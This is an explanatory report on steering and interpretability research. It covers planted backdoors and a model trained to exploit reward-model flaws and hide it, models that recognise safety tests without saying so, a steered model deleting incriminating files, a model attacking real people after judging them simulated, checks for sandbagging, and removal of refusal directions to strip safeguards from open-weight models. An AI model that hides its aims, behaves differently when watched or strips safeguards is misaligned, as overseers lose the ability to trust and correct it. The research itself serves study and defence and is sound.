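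### Finding behaviour planted in test models

Auditors can practise by naming vectors whose meaning is already known, but they need to be able to find things they don't know about. Researchers test this ability on models in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente's team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its training documents described an invented academic paper listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved this way.

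Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to any of the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found explanations of the activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

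The natural language autoencoder may have had an advantage because the researchers built it from the planted model itself, which had been trained on the invented paper. The verbalizer's descriptions may therefore have come partly from that training rather than from the activation. Such descriptions could still satisfy an auditor, but they are weaker evidence about what the model was using when it added the chocolate. Autoencoders trained at a later layer described individual biases but not the general idea. When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, they found the invented paper so quickly that the autoencoder gave no benefit. When they had all the training data, they searched mainly the data from later stages, and the autoencoder did raise their success rate.

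De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Each was a very small change to the weights of the Qwen model, built from one direction that detects the trigger and another that writes the response. One backdoor made the model write "rage, hate, destroy" when Norway was mentioned. For 32 backdoors triggered by an ordinary word, 85% of the MAEM's texts for the writing direction contained a word from the planted response, and 69% of its texts for the detecting direction mentioned the trigger.

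Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because a direction can be read as v or −v and the researchers counted whichever sign gave the better answer. An auditor wouldn't know which sign to use, and the share of texts that named the trigger fell to 35% when texts from both signs were counted together. Another 16 backdoors had a three-digit code as the trigger. For these, the MAEM named the planted response in 21% of its texts but never found the code, so an auditor could learn what such a backdoor does without learning how to trigger it.

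Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with backdoors, some that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and some that had picked up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. This comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It also suggested that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had only hidden it. The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have.

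## Safety tests under steering, and whether the model notices

The auditors in those experiments were looking for behaviour that someone had planted, but developers who check a new model before release don't know whether there is anything to find. They often test the model by putting it in an invented situation where it could do harm unobserved. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and since 2025 they have used steering to suppress it before repeating the test.

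### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

Some models openly say they suspect they are being tested. One example comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the company's tests of the model. When given an opportunity to delete evidence from an audit, the model replies that the scenario "appears to be testing" whether it will.

A model may recognise a test without disclosing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%.

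Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, also point to unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. In some runs the model neither blackmailed anyone nor mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such explanations are hard to verify directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rate of awareness changed as expected. The rate was higher in test transcripts than in real use, and lower after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The measure is therefore useful for comparisons, though the exact rates remain uncertain.

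Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several properties that let people monitor AI systems seem to be weakening.

In its audits, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was aware of being evaluated in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It counted a transcript only if internal evidence connected the awareness to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Steering the model is one way to estimate this effect.

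### Suppressing the recognition in two Claude models

Anthropic's researchers chose fourteen vectors that might represent Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from contrast pairs, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each vector at every token. They chose the steering strength by trial and error and left garbled replies out of the results.

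| Test | Voiced awareness, no steering | Misbehaviour, no steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented opportunities to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the 100 invented scenarios, every vector made the model voice suspicion less often. Most led to misbehaviour in none of the scenarios or in 1–5% of them. The 8–9% is the highest result from fourteen vectors, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical vector. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same length. These reduced voiced suspicion less and led to no misbehaviour, so a general disturbance of the activations doesn't explain the effect.

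Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.5 therefore still did better than Sonnet 4 when its awareness of being tested was weakened. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion every time, yet suppressing the awareness changed its behaviour very little, so a model's stated suspicion can be a poor guide to how much that suspicion affects its behaviour.

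In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. Without steering, it refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but with steering it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether to, which is unusual when models misbehave in such scenarios without steering. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have made the model take every available action without much thought about ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

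The researchers also steered an earlier version from the same training run. Its misbehaviour rose more than the later version's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Later training had therefore improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

For the tests in its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic steered with four vectors, all made from contrast pairs, at one tenth of a typical activation's length. This was roughly the strongest steering that kept strange outputs negligible. The control vectors came from contrast pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They are a stricter control than random vectors because they too are directions that the model uses to process text.

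Of the four vectors, only the one contrasting a test with an ordinary conversation made a clear difference. In automated audits, where another model plays out scenarios with the model under test, this vector made the tested model less likely to say it was being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5, but less than Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector.

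Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Neither suppressing awareness nor suppressing refusal significantly changed the model's scores on two sets of biology questions.

### What a change under steering means

Tests under steering may overstate the risk in real use. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 may recognise attempts at misuse partly by wondering whether a situation is staged, both in tests and in real use. A fraudster's email, for example, is also fake or suspicious. A vector that makes the model less suspicious could therefore make it easier to fool than it would ever be in real use.

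The vectors could also contain something besides awareness of being tested. If a vector were an average of "this is a test" and "behave ethically", subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrast pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

Steering also does not remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers checked this for Opus 4.6 in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the oracle's answer for any of them suggested a test. Steering almost eliminated voiced awareness and substantially reduced unvoiced awareness, but the rate of unvoiced awareness remained fairly high. This counting rule can produce high rates even without awareness, since an oracle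 that was wrong on only 2% of tokens, independently, would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts that contained none. The drop under steering is therefore more informative than the rate that remained.

Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If believing that nothing is real makes a model reckless, suppressing that belief through steering could make the model look safer. Evaluators therefore can't assume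 that a model will behave best in an ordinary test and worst in a steered one.

Outside evaluators usually can't repeat these experiments because they don't have access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need this access to deal with models that are aware of being tested but don't say so. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low, but recommends investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

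### Whether a model can tell that someone is steering it

All these tests assume that the model can't detect the steering. If it could, steering meant to hide the test might reveal it, because users in ordinary conversations can't add vectors to the model's activations. The model could then behave well because it had detected the test.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested this ability in Claude models that had no special training for it. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials he added a vector for a word, made by subtracting the average activation for other words from the activation for that word. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and then identified it correctly. The report had to come before any mention of the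 word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, none of the models released to the public reported a thought. The vectors could have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often.

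Random vectors had to be much longer for the model to notice them, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. When researchers just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injected word. This setup is closer to a safety test, where nobody tells the model about steering. The assumption that models don't notice steering therefore seems to hold most of the time for the Claude models of mid-2025.

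But a model can detect steering and still deny it, so evaluators can't rely on a steered model's answer that it noticed nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) studied a model that denied any injection. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle layers into word scores as if they came from the last layer, and found clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%.

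Much of a model's ability to detect steering seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across many prompts, and the best results when the model responded as a trained assistant. Changes in how developers train models could therefore make detection more or less reliable.

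### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to notice steering. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and made vectors for 500 concepts. To make the vector for London, for example, they took the activation at the end of "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average activation for 152 household words, such as "table". They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers.

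Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to report it and name the concept. The others had no vector, a random vector of the same length, or a concept vector with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities. They then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training.

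| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model gave a false alarm on clean inputs in this test, but each evaluation had only 125 clean trials, so a true false-alarm rate of about 2% could still have produced none. Gemma 2 did give false alarms in other versions of the experiment. When the researchers varied the token that received the vector, it gave them on 4–6% of clean inputs. When they trained it with vectors added a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported an injection on every input, clean or not. The low score for Llama 3 8B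 may also depend on the set-up, since the same model detected 88% of vectors at nearly the same depth in the experiment on layers.

Text in the prompt could mislead the models about the concept. Gemma 2 still named the right concept 89% of the time when the prompt asked about the wrong one, but this rate fell to 70% when earlier text had primed it with another concept.

### Why detection depends on direction

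Activations differ from prompt to prompt even without steering, so a detector has to separate the added vector from this ordinary variation. If the variation follows a bell curve in every direction, the best possible detector for a known vector v at strength α has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is a table of how much the activations vary in each direction, and together with each other. A vector is easy to detect if it points in a direction in which activations normally vary little.

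Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A vector of length 1 along the first number has a ratio of α/2, and one along the second has 2α. If the detector gives a false alarm 1% of the time, then at α = 1 it detects 3% of the vectors along the first number and 37% of those along the second. Doubling α raises these figures to 9% and 95%.

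The formula also implies that detection should rise steeply once the ratio is high enough. In the example, steering along the second number gives detection rates of 9%, 37% and 95% at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. In Gemma 2, the rates at those strengths were 0%, 56% and 94%.

This calculation assumes that the direction to detect is known. The fine-tuned models had learned only directions like those in their training data. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors by other methods and scaled them all to the same length. The table shows results from Gemma 2.

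| Method for making the vector | Cosine with the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 91% |
| Classifier (ridge regression) | 0.70 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

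Detection closely tracked the cosine. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise particular directions rather than unusual activations in general. The random vectors are weak evidence for this because the model was trained to ignore them. The PCA result is better evidence, since the model missed nearly all of those vectors without having been trained to ignore them.

An evaluator or an attacker could therefore try to avoid detection by making vectors differently. But a direction far from the difference of means may also be worse at steering.

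### How different vectors lead to the same answer

The vectors for London and for justice point in different directions, but the model has to report an injection in both cases. Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced how this happens in Gemma 2. At each layer, they subtracted the residual stream without steering from the residual stream with steering. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they added the vector, to about 0.75 at layer 41.

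They describe this as a rotation, although the vector keeps its original direction. Later layers respond to it by adding outputs that share a direction. If a concept vector starts at right angles to the detection direction and later layers add an equally long component along the detection direction, the cosine between the sum and that direction rises from 0 to 0.71.

One fixed formula, a matrix plus a constant, predicted the difference at the last layer for new concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for scaling the original vector. The researchers skipped the intermediate layers and added the predicted difference directly at the last layer. The probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as with normal steering (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave 0.326 and random noise gave 0.309, so what the intermediate layers do to the vector affects detection.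 No small group of attention heads seems to be responsible, since switching heads off hardly changed detection.

Some of this convergence is expected, because the model prepares its next word in the last layer, and its answer has to open in a similar way for every detected concept. More surprisingly, the original Gemma 2 already transformed the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but its version of the final difference didn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected existing processing towards an answer, which may be why a short training run was enough.

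### Detection without resistance

A model that detects a vector might be able to counteract it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this with 150 factual questions, adding vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows the share of trials in which the model gave that answer, averaged over six vector strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
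|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every trained model gave the wrong answer more often than the original model did. Part of the difference arises because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent replies didn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same steering, and their fluent answers were disproportionately wrong.

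The pattern was similar for safety. With a vector that pushed Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance, the trained version complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. But without steering, the trained version already complied with 23% of them and the original with 1%, so roughly two thirds of the gap existed before steering.

Fine-tuning evidently weakened the models in other ways too. Gemma 2's score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight changes at 90% of full strength preserved detection and recovered some of the loss, raising the mathematics score to 33.2%. The experiments can't show that learning to detect steering makes a model easier to steer, because the wider damage from fine-tuning might be responsible. Separating the two effects would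 require a model fine-tuned for just as long on something other than detection.

Detecting the steering vector gave the models no visible protection against it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think the later layers turn the vector into a report without cancelling its effect on the rest of the answer. Nobody had trained the models to cancel that effect, and it is not known whether a model could learn both to detect a vector and to cancel its effect.

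These results don't remove the worry about safety tests. The models had no reason to prefer the correct answer to the one the vector favoured. A model trying to pass a test would only need to recognise the vector and act on that knowledge, without cancelling the vector. The experiments didn't examine this.

### What a steered test can still establish

A steered test is most informative when the model fails it. If suppressing the model's awareness of being tested leads to sabotage and control vectors of the same length don't, the model is capable of sabotage, and its good results without steering depended partly on something the vector removed. The failure rate under steering doesn't estimate the rate in real use, where nobody applies the vector. Comparing two versions of a model under the same steering is more reliable, as with the two versions of Sonnet 4.5.

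A pass is weaker evidence, because some awareness may remain or the model may have noticed the steering. Evaluators can measure unspoken awareness while the vector is active and run the introspection questions at the same layer and strength. Developers can keep examples of steering out of the training data, because a model can easily learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expect steered tests to have only a "limited window of reliability".

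Researchers can also check steering on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are in an evaluation. Researchers can then see whether steering brings back the behaviour the models show outside a test.

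## The direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that strongly influences whether it declines a request. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from declining harmful requests, and adding it made them decline harmless ones. The result helped researchers understand refusal, but also gave people who want models without safeguards a cheap way to get them. Anthropic later steered Claude Opus 4.6 away from refusing in one of its tests of whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities.

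### Removing the direction and adding it

In the removal test, each model received 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally refused. Removing the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe answers much more common.

Arditi and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and also had another model judge whether each reply was harmful. The second score matters because a reply can contain none of these phrases and still give no harmful help. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that phrase matching had counted as answers, of which only 13 gave harmful help.

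For the addition test, the models received 100 harmless requests. One request, given to Gemma 7B, was for three benefits of yoga for physical health. Normally the model listed benefits such as better flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, it refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This result is stronger than the one from the earlier refusal vector for Llama 2, which changed the model's multiple-choice answers but not its free-form writing.

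Because anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its activations, refusal training alone can't prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public.

### What the two tests establish

If the model stops refusing when the direction is removed, the direction was necessary for refusal. The addition test checks whether the direction is also sufficient, which it is if adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request, such as one about yoga.

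A direction can separate two kinds of text without supporting either conclusion. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separated invented names from real ones about seven times as strongly as random directions did. Removing it hardly changed the model's predictions. For instance, after the invented name "Norlandia", the model was about as likely as before to start repeating the name.

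Removing the direction could also stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it can no longer do anything. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested general abilities with the direction removed. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the MMLU exam and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on a truthfulness test fell for all the models they tested, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

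Some models also depended on the direction less than others. With the direction removed, the three Llama 2 models answered 61–80% of harmful requests when they had no system prompt, but only 4–23% with their default one, which contains safety instructions. Three Qwen models answered 75–84% either way. Llama 2 apparently has another way to avoid harmful answers when its system prompt contains safety instructions. This offers little protection in practice, since whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses the system prompt.

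A direction that passes both tests perfectly may not be the only one that does. Suppose a model computes two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 for harmful requests and both 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever a + b is above 1.5.

| Request | Intervention | a | b | a + b | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Harmful | Remove a | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
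| Harmful | Remove b | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Harmless | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Harmless | Add 2 to a | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Harmless | Add 2 to b | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Both directions are necessary and sufficient here.

### Cones of directions

Real models seem to have this property. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for more directions that control refusal. They counted a direction only if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

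They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every direction r that can be built from a few basis vectors without using negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is at least 0

With two basis vectors at right angles, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The cone excludes negative weights because −b₁ would weaken refusal. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

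The basis vectors might still all act on one mechanism. Although they are at right angles, removing one can change how strongly another appears in later layers, because those layers take the altered activations as input. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for independence, under which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting it, each with a weaker effect than the one before. Removing several together stopped more refusals than removing one, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms.

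The search used gradient descent, so these directions, like Hewitt's trained vectors, might play no part when the model processes text. The team tested one and found that specially optimised prompts could suppress it and get past refusals, so text can at least change the model's activations along that direction. The training used the same target answers for every direction, which may have kept the search from finding more varied mechanisms.

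The search also shows that some of the original direction's side effects had little to do with refusal. The new directions reduced the drop in truthfulness test scores by 40% on average, so that drop can't be explained entirely by how close conspiracy theories are to topics the model refuses.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments treat refusal as one behaviour, declining a harmful request, but chat models decline for other reasons too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern things the model can't do, and two concern questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

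Each kind had its own direction. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

However, the directions all had much the same effect when the team added them. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group wrong. Adding the directions increased refusals in both groups, whereas better judgement would have increased them in the first group and reduced them in the second. The table shows some of the results at the strengths the team selected.

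| Kind of refusal behind the direction | Gemma 2, should refuse | Gemma 2, harmless | Llama 3, should refuse | Llama 3, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-refusal | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abilities the model lacks | 98% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 65% | 70% |

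The wording of the refusals differed between directions. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is an AI, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Steering a model towards refusal is a poor safeguard because it increases refusals of harmless requests about as fast as refusals of harmful ones.

The directions differed more when they were removed. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. On a pool of mixed requests, removing the direction for any one kind usually stopped less than a quarter of refusals, while removing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds together stopped 70–87%. Nearly every direction was therefore enough to produce refusal, but no individual direction was necessary for refusal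 in general.

Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which they used on two of the three models. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while many other features were specific to particular topics or styles. Adding any of the directions activates enough of the core to cause a refusal, and the other features affect how the model words the refusal.

### "This is harmful" and "I will refuse"

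A direction that controls every refusal might represent harm rather than refusal. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones also mostly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied requests the models had handled wrongly, either by accepting harmful ones or by refusing harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by the usual test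 of adding a direction and checking whether the model refuses.

The team therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harm direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusals, since a model would be unlikely to refuse by saying "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may simply favour words like "No", whatever the model's judgement. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team accepts that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way.

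According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), this causal evidence came from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested the separation on 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. A signal about the request itself should rank those requests in the same order in both models, whereas a signal about the decision to refuse should follow each model's own behaviour. Their measure is 0 for a signal about the request, and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

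Other work supports this. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations when the model refuses is nearly at right angles to the direction for harm, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, reduced refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero but hardly affected the model's moral judgements. The directions for moral content formed during pretraining, while the refusal direction came mostly from later training, which could explain why it is so easy to remove without damaging anything else. This may not hold for all models, since refusal in a Llama model seemed to draw on a broader range of moral content.

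Defenders may be able to use this separation to catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. They built a monitor called Latent Guard that uses the harm signal to detect such requests, and reported that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

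That advantage disappeared when Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar reworded the requests. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, the monitor caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32% and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. In every model tested, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a request was better than Latent Guard at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. The models may represent harm separately from refusal, but rewording a request can easily make this representation inaccurate too.

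### What survives of the single direction

The original claim still holds in part. In many chat models, changing the activations along one well-chosen direction is enough to turn most safety refusals on or off. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that this also works in Falcon-Mamba, a model built without attention. The refusal direction from an ordinary language model still controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba after being rotated to fit its activations.

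The evidence doesn't support the claim that a model has only one direction that controls refusal, or that this direction is the model's concept of harm. Vectors made for unrelated purposes can also disrupt refusal, and some people make vectors specifically to weaken it.

Steering also controls refusal less directly in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, with 8 billion parameters, in *Beyond a Single Direction*. Steering reversed fewer than half of the model's refusals when its original reasoning was kept, but nearly all of them when it wrote new reasoning under steering. The written reasoning therefore helps maintain a refusal, but gives little protection if steering can change the reasoning too.

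### Whether to publish

Arditi and colleagues argued that their paper made it only marginally easier to strip safeguards from open-weight models. People could already do this by fine-tuning, though the new method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They saw a benefit in showing how fragile the safeguards were, and thought agreement on this was crucial for future policy and research because misuse would become more serious as models became more capable.

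Demand for such models predates the paper. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The number of new ones began to rise in April 2023, fourteen months before the refusal-direction paper appeared.

In hindsight, "marginally" looks too low. Models stripped of their safeguards by this kind of method are usually called "abliterated". Hugging Face listed about 600 of them in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). They now outnumber models stripped in other ways, and free software has automated the work. Such counts overstate how often someone strips a model, because many entries are copies. Of the 12,360 entries connected with removed safeguards in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), about two thirds were compressed versions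 of existing models. But the copies make stripped models easier to obtain. Nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened without the paper, since other researchers were already working on similar methods.

Uncensored models have some legitimate uses, and WYSU mentions cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. The developer of one tool for removing refusal argues that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. WYSU also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to plan an attack.

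The benefits to defenders are harder to measure. Researchers have used the paper's findings to design new defences, such as *HARC* (2026), a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions together so that suppressing one without the other is harder. The paper has not yet had an obvious effect on decisions about releasing models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defends the value of open models but recommends testing, before release, how well their safeguards resist removal. It adds that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly shown in public that its safeguards can't be removed.

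Software security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Publication therefore exposed every existing model permanently, while the benefit depends on what developers do with later ones. Arditi and colleagues could have reported the results of their two tests and withheld the code and the permanent version of the method. This would probably have gained only a little time, because the techniques they combined were already public.

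On balance, there is a stronger case for publishing the finding than for publishing a ready-made tool. Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, developers and governments need to know that its refusals can be removed, and a convincing demonstration is enough to show this. A demonstration also gives developers a reason to work on protections that don't depend on refusal. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since removing refusals can't expose information the model never learned. According to WYSU, early research suggests that filtering out material about biological weapons can reduce how often a model gives dangerous information.

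## Harmless steering vectors that weaken refusal

A developer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Suppose a company steers its chat model to be more agreeable, or to answer in a format that other software can read. It checks that the vector works and that the answers are still good, then puts the model online. Two studies from 2026 found that such a model may answer harmful requests it would have refused before steering. Users need no access to the activations to get these answers, because the company has already done the steering.

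### An audit of six models

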